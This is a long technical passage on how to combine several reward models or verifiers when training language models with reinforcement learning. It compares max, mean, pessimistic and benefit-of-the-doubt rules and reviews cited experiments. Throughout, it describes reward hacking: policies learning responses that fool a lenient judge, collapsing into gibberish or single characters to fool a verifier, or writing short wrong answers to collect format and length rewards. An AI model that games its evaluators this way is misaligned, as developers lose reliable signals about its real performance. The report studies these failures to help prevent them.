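Hahami and colleagues arrive at the same formula from the question of what to do when the true reward is uncertain. They derive one optimistic and one pessimistic answer. (They use β for the parameter in both. Here it is τ, since β is the KL coefficient. They set the two equal for simplicity but note that they do different jobs.)

Their argument applies to a panel of judges if we treat the J scores as J equally likely values of one true reward. The optimistic derivation defines a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(reward/τ) after the reward scale is shifted so that no reward is above zero. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards gives the mean of exp(s_j/τ), which Bayes' rule multiplies by the response's probability under the starting policy. The usual form is starting probability times exp(reward/τ),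 so the effective reward is L, the formula above.

The pessimistic derivation imagines an adversary who chooses how much to believe each judge and wants the reward to be low. The adversary pays a penalty of τ times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. The best choice is weights proportional to exp(−s_j/τ), and the resulting reward is

L₋ = −τ · log[(exp(−s₁/τ) + … + exp(−s_J/τ)) / J].

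For large τ, a large penalty keeps the adversary's weights nearly equal, so L₋ is close to the mean. For small τ, L₋ is close to the lowest score. By Jensen's inequality, L is at least the mean and L₋ is at most the mean. For the exploit at τ = 0.1, the mean is 0.525, the optimistic reward L is 0.88 and the pessimistic reward L₋ is 0.17. The good response gets 0.7 under both rewards.

If τ equals β, the optimal policy under the optimistic reward is proportional to π₀(y) times the average of exp(s_j/β). This is a weighted average of the policies that training against each judge alone would have produced, with more weight on judges that give high scores to what the policy can write. At β = 0.1, training on the lenient judge alone would make the exploit 20.5% of responses, and training on the strict judge alone would make it practically zero. With τ also at 0.1, the exploit makes up 11.4% of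 responses under the optimistic reward and 0.01% under the pessimistic reward.

The optimistic formula is sound if each judge really is equally likely to be right about the response at hand. A policy in training makes that assumption less and less plausible, because it seeks out exactly those responses on which some judge is too generous. (Optimism can still be useful for exploring uncertain options, which is a separate argument for later.)

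When the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the two formulas simplify to μ + v/(2τ) and μ − v/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version as a default for small groups of reward models, because such groups give poor estimates of anything beyond mean and variance. They also warn that it can be too pessimistic when τ is small. For the exploit at τ = 0.1, it gives −1.28, which is well below the 0.1 that the harsher judge awarded, so no weighting of the judges could produce it.

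### Why treating the weights as constants changes nothing

A programmer who notices that the response influences the evaluators' weights may try to block that influence with a machine-learning library command, often called "detach" or "stop gradient". The command makes the program treat a computed quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust the model. Applying it to the weights has no effect on ordinary policy-gradient training.

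The reason is in the formula for the gradient. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the direction that raises the average reward is

average of R(y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y),

taken over responses y that the policy wrote. R(y) enters only as a number. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, notes that this estimator doesn't need the gradient of the reward function, which is why it works even when the function is a black box. The detach command removes a derivative that the calculation never used. The exploit's reward is still 0.95, so training reinforces it as before.

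The example makes this concrete. For an idealized policy with one adjustable parameter per response, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives the gradient for response y as

π(y) · [R(y) − average reward],

where R includes the KL penalty, which is zero at the start of training. Under the max rule, the average reward at the start is 0.5825 and the exploit's gradient is 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.5825) = +0.0037. Under the mean it is 0.01 × (0.525 − 0.578) = −0.0005. The max rule pushes the exploit up from the first step and the mean pushes it down, whether or not anyone has detached the weights.

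Detaching does make a difference in less common setups that pass gradients through the scores themselves. There it removes the second term in the bracket of the softmax slope and leaves w_j. Since w_j is the slope of L, the program then follows the gradient of the optimistic reward. It no longer penalizes a higher score from the strict judge, but it still pushes mainly toward a higher score from the most generous judge.

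None of this applies to a selector that stops learning before training starts, like the frozen bandit of Nguyen and colleagues.

### Searching through many candidates

A system can also exploit its evaluators without any training, by writing K candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward. With the starting policy in the example, the chance that at least one candidate is the exploit is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, for K = 16, and 47% for K = 64. Under the max rule, the exploit wins whenever it appears. Under the mean, it wins only if no candidate is good, which has a probability of about 0.01% for K = 16. Choosing among 16 candidates is not much optimization. By a formula that Eisenstein and colleagues cite, it changes the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of at most 1.8. Training under the max rule at β = 0.05 changes it by 3.3.

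Search does harm even without a known exploit, because the highest score is more likely than others to contain an error in its favor. Suppose J = 4 evaluators score K = 16 equally good candidates, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Under the max rule, the winning score contains the largest of 64 errors, which averages about 2.3σ. Under the mean, each candidate's error has a standard deviation of σ/2, and the largest of 16 such errors averages about 0.9σ.

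This comparison is slightly unfair to the max rule. The highest of four errors averages 1.0σ even without selection, and inflation that all candidates share doesn't affect which one wins. Selection accounts for about 1.3σ, compared with 0.9σ. So the max rule is somewhat worse when errors are random and independent. It does far more damage when a particular kind of response reliably fools one evaluator, as the exploit does.

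Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper limit for any fixed weights. Apart from an offset that all candidates for a prompt share, the expected overstatement of the selected response is at most

√(2v · log K),

where v bounds the spread of the weighted error. With independent errors of equal size, v is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so it is σ²/4 for the plain mean of four evaluators. The theorem also limits the loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate available, to twice this amount. It needs errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but the candidates need not be independent of each other.

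The proof starts from the assumption about tails, which means that the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ, where z is the weighted error of one candidate. For positive λ, the largest of K errors is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the sum of all K terms exp(λz). Taking averages gives a limit of (log K)/λ + λv/2, which is √(2v log K) at the best choice of λ. For the plain mean with K = 16, the limit is 1.18σ, somewhat above the actual 0.9σ.

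The proof assumes that z is a fixed combination of the evaluators' errors, so it fails when the weights depend on the response. If an evaluator's weight rises when its error is large, the weighted error no longer averages zero. With one candidate (K = 1), the limit is zero because log 1 = 0, but the max rule overstates quality by 1.0σ. The limit is still too low with the largest possible v, the one for a single evaluator. With four candidates it would then be 1.67σ, but the max rule overstates quality by 1.77σ on average.

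A weighted average of errors cannot exceed the largest error if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the error of the candidate chosen from K is at most the largest of J·K individual errors. The same proof then gives a weaker limit of √(2σ² · log(JK)), or 2.88σ in the example. Adding an evaluator loosens this limit, but adding an independent one tightens the limit for the mean.

Real evaluators are far from independent, which narrows the advantage of averaging. Afrin and Shihab measured four reward models from three model families and found that averaging them reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. With that much correlation, the mean's expected overstatement in the example rises from 0.9σ to about 1.4σ, while the max rule's hardly changes. In their tests with 32 candidates, replacing one reward model with the mean of four cut the overstatement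 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures measure error against another reward model, so they don't capture mistakes that it shares with the panel.

The theorem covers selection from a fixed generator. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero given everything that came before. Policy training can break that condition because the policy learns where the errors are.

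### Combining verifiers

When verifiers can only accept or reject, choosing the rule means choosing how many must accept. Suppose three verifiers each accept 5% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones, independently. If only one of them were used on a hard prompt where 10% of the answers are right, 36% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers, if a tenth are right | Acceptance of a wrong answer that always fools one verifier |
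|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any verifier accepts (max rule) | 14.3% | 0.8% | 56% | 100% |
| Majority accepts | 0.7% | 10.4% | 7% | 9.75% |
| All accept | 0.01% | 48.8% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

All three verifiers reject a wrong answer with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so at least one accepts it 14.3% of the time. All three reject a right answer only 0.8% of the time, since 0.2³ = 0.008. The any-accepts rule is appealing because it rewards nearly every right answer, even if the verifiers are harsh.

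The last column matters more in training, where the policy can learn to produce one specific kind of answer. Under the any-accepts rule, a wrong answer that one verifier always accepts earns an average reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.992 for a right answer, and it may be much easier to produce. A majority rule accepts that wrong answer only if one of the other two verifiers also errs.

Requiring all three verifiers to accept eliminates nearly all wrong answers but also rejects almost half of the right ones. If a group of sampled answers contains only one right answer, every answer in the group will often get zero reward, and GRPO then provides no learning signal for that prompt. The majority rule looks best in this example, but that depends on the independence assumption. A wrong answer that all three verifiers accept passes under every rule in the table.

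### When one evaluator is much easier to satisfy

The mean has no weighting premium, but a policy can still gain reward under it by satisfying one evaluator and neglecting the other. This can happen when the evaluators check different things, such as correctness and brevity, and one is easier to satisfy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove this for a simple model with two accept-or-reject rewards, one easy and one hard, where the policy chooses which to pursue. With probability η, either choice earns both rewards. Otherwise, pursuing the easy reward earns only that one, while pursuing the hard reward earns only the hard one with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time.

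Now combine the rewards by any formula f that treats them equally, never pays less for more successes, and pays more for one success than for none. The easy choice has the higher expected reward, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · [f(one success) − f(no success)].

Li and colleagues show that, under the average GRPO update, the policy ends up always making the easy choice, even if it starts out favoring the hard one. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard reward is not even very hard, and the easy choice is still ahead by 0.045 under the mean and 0.09 under the max rule. The max rule doubles the advantage, and it also pays nothing extra for earning both rewards. (Paying only when both rewards are earned falls outside the theorem. The two choices then tie in this model, at 0.1 each.)

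Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If correctness and brevity were equally valuable, the easy choice would be the right one, but a short wrong answer is usually worthless. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal fixed weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. This happened with fixed weights, so replacing response-dependent weights with fixed ones solves only part of the problem.

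### When the evaluators use different scales

All the calculations so far assume that a score of 0.7 means the same from every evaluator. If it doesn't, a positive-sign rule may rely on a single evaluator for reasons unrelated to the response.

Adding 1 to all of the strict judge's scores in the example gives the three responses 1.7, 1.5 and 1.1. The max rule then uses the strict judge's score for every response, and the exploit ranks last. If the 1 is added to the lenient judge's scores instead, the max rule always uses the lenient judge's score, and the exploit ranks first. The mean ranks the responses the same way in both cases, because adding a constant to one judge's scores raises all three means equally.

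This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary and, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, can even differ from prompt to prompt. One reward model may therefore dominate on cooking questions and another on legal ones only because their zero points differ. In that case, taking the lowest or median score is as meaningless as taking the highest. To fix this, they add a small term to each reward model's training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in every compared pair toward zero. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't have this problem.

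A wider scale is worse than a shifted one because it can also change which response the mean prefers. If the lenient judge scores from 0 to 10 while the strict judge still scores from 0 to 1, the good response gets 7 and 0.7 and the exploit gets 9.5 and 0.1. The max rule uses the lenient judge for all three responses, and the mean now also prefers the exploit, by 4.8 to 3.85. Multiplying all scores by 10 has the same effect on softmax weights as dividing τ by 10, so a temperature that is mild on one scale can amount to the max rule on another.

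Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how strongly each reward influences training when GRPO simply adds several rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

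In a translation experiment, a small Llama model learned to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. In a published example, the trained model answered with a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

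Mismatched scales are common. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper on training medical models, reports that adding 0-or-1 rubric marks directly to continuous reward-model scores lets the component with the larger numerical range dominate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The models differed considerably in the scores they gave and in the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so correcting the offsets alone would not have made their scores comparable.

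Shared instructions don't guarantee that evaluators use a scale the same way either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), several language-model judges received the same prompt template and the same 0-to-10 scale with described levels, but they used different parts of the range, and each needed its own threshold for each task. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, rescales every reward model's scores separately for each prompt before combining them. Any rule that compares scores across evaluators needs a common scale, but the premium can remain even with one, as it did in the example, where the two judges shared a scale from the start.

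## When giving weight to the most favorable evaluator is justified

In the previous section's example, the lenient judge was wrong about the exploit. Suppose instead that the response with scores of 0.95 and 0.1 is an excellent answer in an unusual form, and the strict judge cannot follow it. The max rule then correctly ranks it first, while the mean wrongly ranks it below the merely good answer. The scores are the same in both cases, so any case for favoring the highest one has to rest on information beyond the scores. Four arguments are meant to provide it. Economists have also used a similar rule for decades to compare countries and hospitals.

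### Recovering right answers that a verifier rejects

Many mathematical verifiers match strings or parse expressions, so they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *TinyV* (2025) names ordinary words in the response or the reference answer as the main cause, and adds a small language model that recovers such answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers accepted few wrong answers on a public set of mathematics problems, but they accepted only 84% of right answers, compared with 92% for model-based verifiers.

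The max rule accepts an answer if either verifier does, and we can calculate when this helps. Suppose the strict verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the difference t − f, called Youden's index, to predict the outcome of training with a noisy verifier. If the index is positive, errors mostly slow training. If it is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the policy worse. At the same index, a high false positive rate often did more damage than a high false negative rate.

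Now a second verifier checks everything the first one rejects, and accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The index changes by

(1 − t)·a − (1 − f)·b.

If t is 0.84, f is 0.01 and the second verifier recovers half of the missed answers, the index rises as long as b is below about 8%. But even when b is well below that limit, the second verifier can add more wrong answers than right ones on a hard prompt. If a tenth of the answers are right and b is 2%, it adds 1.8 wrong answers per hundred and 0.8 right ones, so 69% of the answers it adds are wrong.

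The index still rises by 0.06 in that case, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If the 2% consists of one kind of wrong answer that the second verifier always accepts, the pair accepts 92% of right answers and 100% of that kind, so the index for that comparison is −0.08. The argument for a second opinion therefore holds only if the second verifier has few false positives that the policy can find and repeat, and a low error rate on a fixed dataset doesn't establish this.

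Two findings support the worry. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built specific error patterns into a verifier for a simple task. Some patterns only delayed learning, while others stopped it early or made it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted well which would happen. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that fine-tuning a model-based verifier for higher accuracy created new ways to hack it.

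*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found more encouraging results for false positives that occur naturally when a program's tests are too weak. Their share stayed flat or fell slightly during training, and a planned continuation to twice the length also found no growth. The averages don't show that, in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an analysis could have flagged in advance. Still, natural false positives don't necessarily increase with training. I expect executable tests to be safer in this respect than a language-model judge, because the policy can adapt its text to the judge.

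### Letting the specialist decide

A panel may include one judge that is reliable on contract law and another that is reliable on medicine. On a question about contracts, averaging their scores dilutes the only reliable one. The max rule follows the contract judge if the medical judge tends to give low scores outside its specialty, but not if it tends to give high ones.

A small model makes this precise. Suppose that exactly one of two judges is competent to assess a response, and that it accepts good responses and rejects bad ones without error. The other judge accepts with probability q, whatever the quality. The judges disagree about a good response only if the incompetent one rejects it, and about a bad response only if the incompetent one accepts it. If a share g of all responses is good, a response that divides the judges is good with probability

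g(1 − q) / [g(1 − q) + (1 − g)q].

With g at 0.3, a response that gets a split verdict has a 79% chance of being good if q is 0.1, so one acceptance is good evidence. If q is 0.5, the chance is 30%, the same as before anyone judged the response. If q is 0.9, it is under 5%, and a split verdict almost always means that the incompetent judge accepted a bad response. Training can move a system from the first case to the last, because the policy learns to write what the incompetent judge accepts. A developer who measured q before training would then be relying on an outdated number.

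Evidence that an evaluator is competent therefore has to come from something other than the high score it gave. Often the prompt is enough. If a question is about contracts, we can tell which evaluator to trust before the policy has written anything. But sometimes the right evaluator depends on the response, as when two solutions to the same problem use different branches of mathematics.

Wu and Lu's router handles such cases using a record of each reward model's past accuracy on labeled pairs. When two reward models disagree about a pair, exactly one is right, so the disagreement can be treated as a match that the correct model wins. A statistical model, of the same form as the one that turns human choices into reward scores, converts these results into an ability score for each reward model on a given kind of pair. A second output, trained on all the labeled pairs, predicts whether each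 reward model will label a pair correctly.

The router's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar pairs, though, so a developer who relies on such a record needs new labels to cover the policy's responses as they change.

### Optimism that new evidence can correct

Some learning algorithms overrate uncertain options on purpose. A learner that always picks the option with the best estimate may never try a better one that it initially underrated. Adding a bonus for uncertainty makes it try that option and correct its estimate.

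Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, apply this idea to language models. In each round, their algorithm draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and obtains a new label saying which is better. It refits the reward function to all the labels so far, adds a bonus, and computes the policy that is best for the inflated reward. The bonus is proportional to

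U = largest value of d / √(ξ + d₁² + … + d_n²),

where d is how much two candidate reward functions disagree about the new pair, d₁ to d_n are their disagreements about the n pairs that already have labels, and ξ is a small constant. The bonus is large only if two reward functions can agree on the labeled pairs and still disagree about this one.

If the policy keeps producing the same pair, all the disagreements in the formula are equal and U is at most 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 labels. When a mistaken bonus leads the policy to a bad response, the label shows that the response is bad and the bonus shrinks. Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss from such mistakes over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T if the true reward function is among the candidates.

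The max rule with fixed judges has no such correction. The exploit in the running example earns the same premium of 0.425 every time the policy writes it. Reinforcement learning resembles the online case in that the policy keeps writing new responses, but with frozen evaluators, the information about response quality is as fixed as a dataset collected in advance.

For fixed data, theory recommends pessimism instead. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) attributes the difference to coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the learned policy will do. An online learner creates its own coverage by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the coverage in its data and has to be pessimistic to guard against the gaps.

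Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, combine the two attitudes in one formula. Their method picks the reward function r that minimizes

(prediction loss of r on the labeled pairs) − s·α·V(r).

Here V(r) is the highest value of average reward minus KL penalty that any policy could reach if r were the true reward function, and α sets how strong the adjustment is. If new labels keep arriving, s is +1, which makes the method favor reward functions under which a policy could do very well. If the labels are fixed, s is −1.

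Adding a constant to every reward would raise V without changing any prediction, so they require the average reward to be zero over a fixed distribution of responses. As a result, the optimistic version pushes the policy away from those responses, and the pessimistic version pulls it toward them. In their experiments, each version improved results in the setting it was meant for.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) apply pessimism with fixed data in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They start with an ordinary reward model, repeatedly pick the responses it scores highest, and adjust the model to lower those scores relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human labels, so high scores remain only if the labels support them.

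On a summarization task, Xu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate summaries, then compared it with a human-written one. The selected summary won 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty, and it performed well despite moving far from its starting point. This is one way to avoid the drawback of a large β described earlier. However, they warn that too much pessimism rules out good policies, and their theoretical guarantee covers only comparisons with policies that the dataset represents well.

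A developer who wants to use the optimistic argument therefore needs reliable new labels for the responses that score higher because of the optimistic weighting, and has to update the evaluators with them before the policy changes much. Labels from the lenient judge would not help, since they would repeat its mistake.

### Serving people who want different things

The previous arguments assume that a response has one true quality, which the evaluators estimate. That assumption can fail when users have different preferences. If one group likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a formal answer is good for the first group and bad for the second, and neither group is mistaken. It may then seem fair to give full credit to a response that suits some users very well.

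Suppose a formal answer is worth 0.9 to the first group and 0.2 to the second, a casual answer is worth the reverse, and a plain answer is worth 0.5 to both. Under the max rule, formal and casual answers both earn 0.9. A policy that always writes formal answers gets the highest possible reward, even though each answer is worth only 0.2 to the second group. The rule uses only the highest score for each answer, so the reward is the same whether the answers always favor one group or alternate between the two.

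*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) protects the worst-off group instead. It computes each group's average reward over everything the policy writes and chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest average, minus the usual KL penalty. Ignoring the penalty, it would choose an even mix of formal and casual answers in the example, which gives both groups 0.55. Always writing plain answers gives both groups 0.5, and always writing formal ones gives the second group 0.2.

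Taking the minimum over averages allows a response to please one group and disappoint another, as long as other responses make up for it. Scoring every response by its lowest evaluator would instead give formal and casual answers 0.2 each and leave only plain ones. In the earlier classification, the weights used with averages depend on the state of training and have a negative sign. At each step, the group with the lowest average gets all the weight for the next update, and a single response can hardly change which group that is.

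The method must also identify the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best explains that user's choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats. A single reward model would instead learn a blend of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. When the majority had ten times as many users as the minority, a single model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

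Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of opposing preferences and compared its answers with the starting model's.

| Preference set | Single reward, groups 10:1 | Single reward, groups 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: majority / minority | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Second: majority / minority | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
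| Third: majority / minority | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The figures are win rates. MaxMin's advantage for the minority is 10 to 15 points over the first column, but its reward models seem to have been trained on data from equally large groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin's advantage over that column is 8 points in one case and 2 to 3 in the others. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers. The experiment clearly shows that a single reward can neglect a minority, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the MaxMin rule itself.

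If the prompt shows who is asking, no compromise is necessary, because the system can set the weights according to that person's group before the policy writes anything. If the system doesn't know who is asking, it could offer a formal and a casual answer and let the reader choose, so that everyone gets an answer worth 0.9 to them. This takes a maximum over responses for each reader, whereas the max rule takes a maximum over readers for each response.

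The max rule itself is justified only when pleasing any one group is enough, as it might be for a writer who needs one enthusiastic audience. It also requires evaluators that represent people's preferences. The two judges in the running example don't meet this requirement when the question is whether an answer is correct, because a wrong dosage is wrong even for people who like the answer's formatting.

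### Benefit-of-the-doubt weights

Economists have faced a similar problem when ranking countries on several indicators at once, because the ranking can depend heavily on the weights. Tofallis (2022), in *Objective Weights for Scoring*, cites research on the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights for climate, health, security and the economy, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, with 59 areas in both groups.

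Data envelopment analysis, which Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced in 1978, removes the need to choose common weights by giving each unit, such as a country, hospital or bank branch, the weights most favorable to it. Melyn and Moesen applied the method to countries' economic performance in 1991, and that version became known as "benefit of the doubt".

Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, build the formula in steps. A country's score is its weighted sum of indicators divided by the highest weighted sum that any country reaches with the same weights. The country then gets the weights that make this ratio as large as possible. Only the ratio matters, so the weights can be scaled until the highest sum is 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For unit c with indicator values y_c1 to y_cm, it is

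maximize w₁·y_c1 + … + w_m·y_cm,

subject to w₁·y_j1 + … + w_m·y_jm ≤ 1 for every unit j, and no negative weights.

The program runs once for each unit. The weights need not sum to 1, because the constraints set their scale.

Cherchye and colleagues argue that scoring each country with its own most favorable weights is justified when people don't agree on fixed weights. They then take a country's strong results in one area as a sign that the country gives that area priority. With this method, no country can blame a low score on unfair weights. In their illustration with seven indicators of a knowledge economy, each country got its best weights within limits based on the opinions of 11 experts. Germany still scored 79%, while Denmark scored 100%. Germany's score is better evidence of its relative performance than a low rank under someone else's weights would be.

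The method also solves part of the scale problem from the previous section. Multiplying one indicator by 10 divides its weight by 10 and leaves every score unchanged. But adding a constant changes the scores, so they still depend on the arbitrary zero points of reward models.

None of this literature is about training language models, and the comparison with reward weighting is this report's own analogy. It is easy to try on the three responses from the previous section, with the two judges as indicators.

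| Response | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Weights that achieve the best score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 and 0 | 1 |
| Good | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 |

The exploit reaches 1 by putting all its weight on the lenient judge. No constraint prevents this, because the good response gets only 0.74 with those weights. The good response also reaches 1, for example with equal weights, which give the exploit 0.75. The mediocre response can reach at most 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, because the good response beats it by the same ratio with both judges.

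This is milder than the max rule, which ranked the exploit first. If these scores were fixed rewards and β were 0.05, the exploit would make up 2.5% of the policy's responses, compared with 78.7% under the max rule and 0.08% under the mean. Because the exploit and the good response tie, training would favor neither, so an exploit that started out more common than the good response would stay more common.

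The example also shows the method's known faults, starting with zero weights. Tofallis analyzes 14 hospitals by their numbers of doctors, nurses, inpatients and outpatients. Half of the hospitals gave outpatients a weight of zero, and three gave zero weight to both doctors and outpatients, so their scores depended only on inpatients per nurse. A hospital that gives outpatients zero weight could stop treating them without lowering its score. Similarly, the strict judge's score for the exploit could fall from 0.1 to 0 and the exploit would still get 1.

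The second fault is that the method produces ties. Five of the 14 hospitals scored 100%, but when Tofallis fitted one common set of weights to the scores, they ranked 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), one of the method's assumptions is that all countries that are best on any single indicator rank equally. In its example with 23 countries and eight technology indicators, Finland, Sweden and the United States tied at 1. The handbook adds that the best weights are often not unique. The exploit, for instance, scores 1 with any weight on the strict judge between 0 and 0.42, so the weights are a poor guide to why it succeeded. *Benefit of the doubt approach to assessing the research performance*, which rates Australian universities, also lists zero weights and the inability to rank top-scoring units as basic shortcomings.

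Both faults make it hard to tell good units from one-sided ones. Tofallis describes a unit that produces 1 of some output where four others produce more than 20, yet scores 100% because it leads on the other output. Units just behind such a "maverick" also score close to 100%. The problem grows with the number of indicators and shrinks with the number of units, which is bad news for a reward. A group of eight responses scored on eight criteria could all tie at 1 if each led on one criterion, and GRPO would then have nothing to learn from. (Economists have developed remedies, including limits on the weights and scoring every unit with the weights that others chose. Both reappear later as tools for reward design.)

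The justification for favorable weighting applies less well to model responses than its faults do. A country may have good reasons to favor one goal over another, and its results may reflect that choice. A response has no priorities of its own, so a high score from one evaluator shows only how that evaluator rated it. Countries and banks also adapt slowly to how others rate them. University executives study league tables to see which factors to improve, as Tofallis notes, but changing a university takes years. A policy trained on the score changes after every batch in whatever direction raised the score, so it adapts to the rule far more directly than a country or a bank does.

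## What training runs have shown

The most direct test of the max rule would be to train one language model twice from the same starting point, once on the highest score from a panel of evaluators and once on the mean score, and compare the two models on a reference measure. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment. One may exist elsewhere, but the available evidence comes from experiments that share only part of this design.

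Studies that compare ways of combining evaluators tend to omit the max rule. Coste and colleagues tried the mean and the lowest score, but not the highest. *EvoLM* (2026), a method in which a model and the rubrics used to train it improve together, compared five ways of combining five small judges: the average, a majority vote, a reward that falls when the judges disagree, and two formulas based on score margins. The disagreement penalty produced the best final model. Adding judges did not improve the training signal, probably because the judges used the scoring scale differently.

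Averaging the evaluators' scores can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a solution's reward depends on how likely a language model is to answer "Yes" to a question about it. One run averaged this reward over the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising. A comparison of the mean and max rules would therefore have to measure how soon and how badly each one fails.

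### A second verifier for rejected answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* comes closest to testing the max rule in training. Its hybrid verifier uses a language model to check only the answers that a rule-based program rejects, which amounts to the max rule, as explained earlier.

The language model was added because rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers. On 8,000 answers from four mathematics datasets, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, more than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct (precision), but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average (recall). Recall fell to 78% for a strong model's answers on the hardest dataset. Adding a language model raised overall recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%.

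The study then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, where it had averaged 41.0% before training. In two of the runs, the second verifier was the same small DeepSeek model, used as released in one run and after fine-tuning on verification in the other. The middle columns of the table show how each verifier handled answers that the program had rejected.

| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Best benchmark average after training |
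|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| Small DeepSeek model as released | 0.70 | 0.50 | 57.3% |
| Same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.69 | 0.58 | 55.6% |

The released model improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by about 26%. With the fine-tuned model, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps, and accuracy then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The 55.6% in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates how far accuracy fell.

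The static figures did not predict the collapse. Random guessing had a precision of 0.07 on the rejected answers, so about 7% of them were right. Together with the table, this implies that the released model accepted about 1.6% of the wrong answers it saw and the fine-tuned model about 2.0%. If the first verifier has the average recall of 86%, Youden's index rises by about 0.05 with the released model and 0.06 with the fine-tuned one. The index is therefore slightly higher with the fine-tuned model, even though its run collapsed.

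Direct attacks on the verifiers don't explain the difference either. The study paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answers. The released model accepted 24% of the empty-symbol answers and 21% of the gibberish, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned model. Both models were easy to fool, but only the policy trained with the fine-tuned model learned to exploit its verifier. The study suggests that its policies may have been too weak to exploit the released model. If so, a stronger policy or longer training could erase the 2.3-point gain.

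xVerify-3B, a type of verifier that outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning that a response could steer, did much better. It accepted at most about 1% of the fake answers in the main attack categories. When the study used it to train a policy, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

Further evidence supports the general finding that recovering wrongly rejected answers helps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists a run that scored 51.8 with a rule-based checker's natural false negatives and 54.5 once those were corrected.

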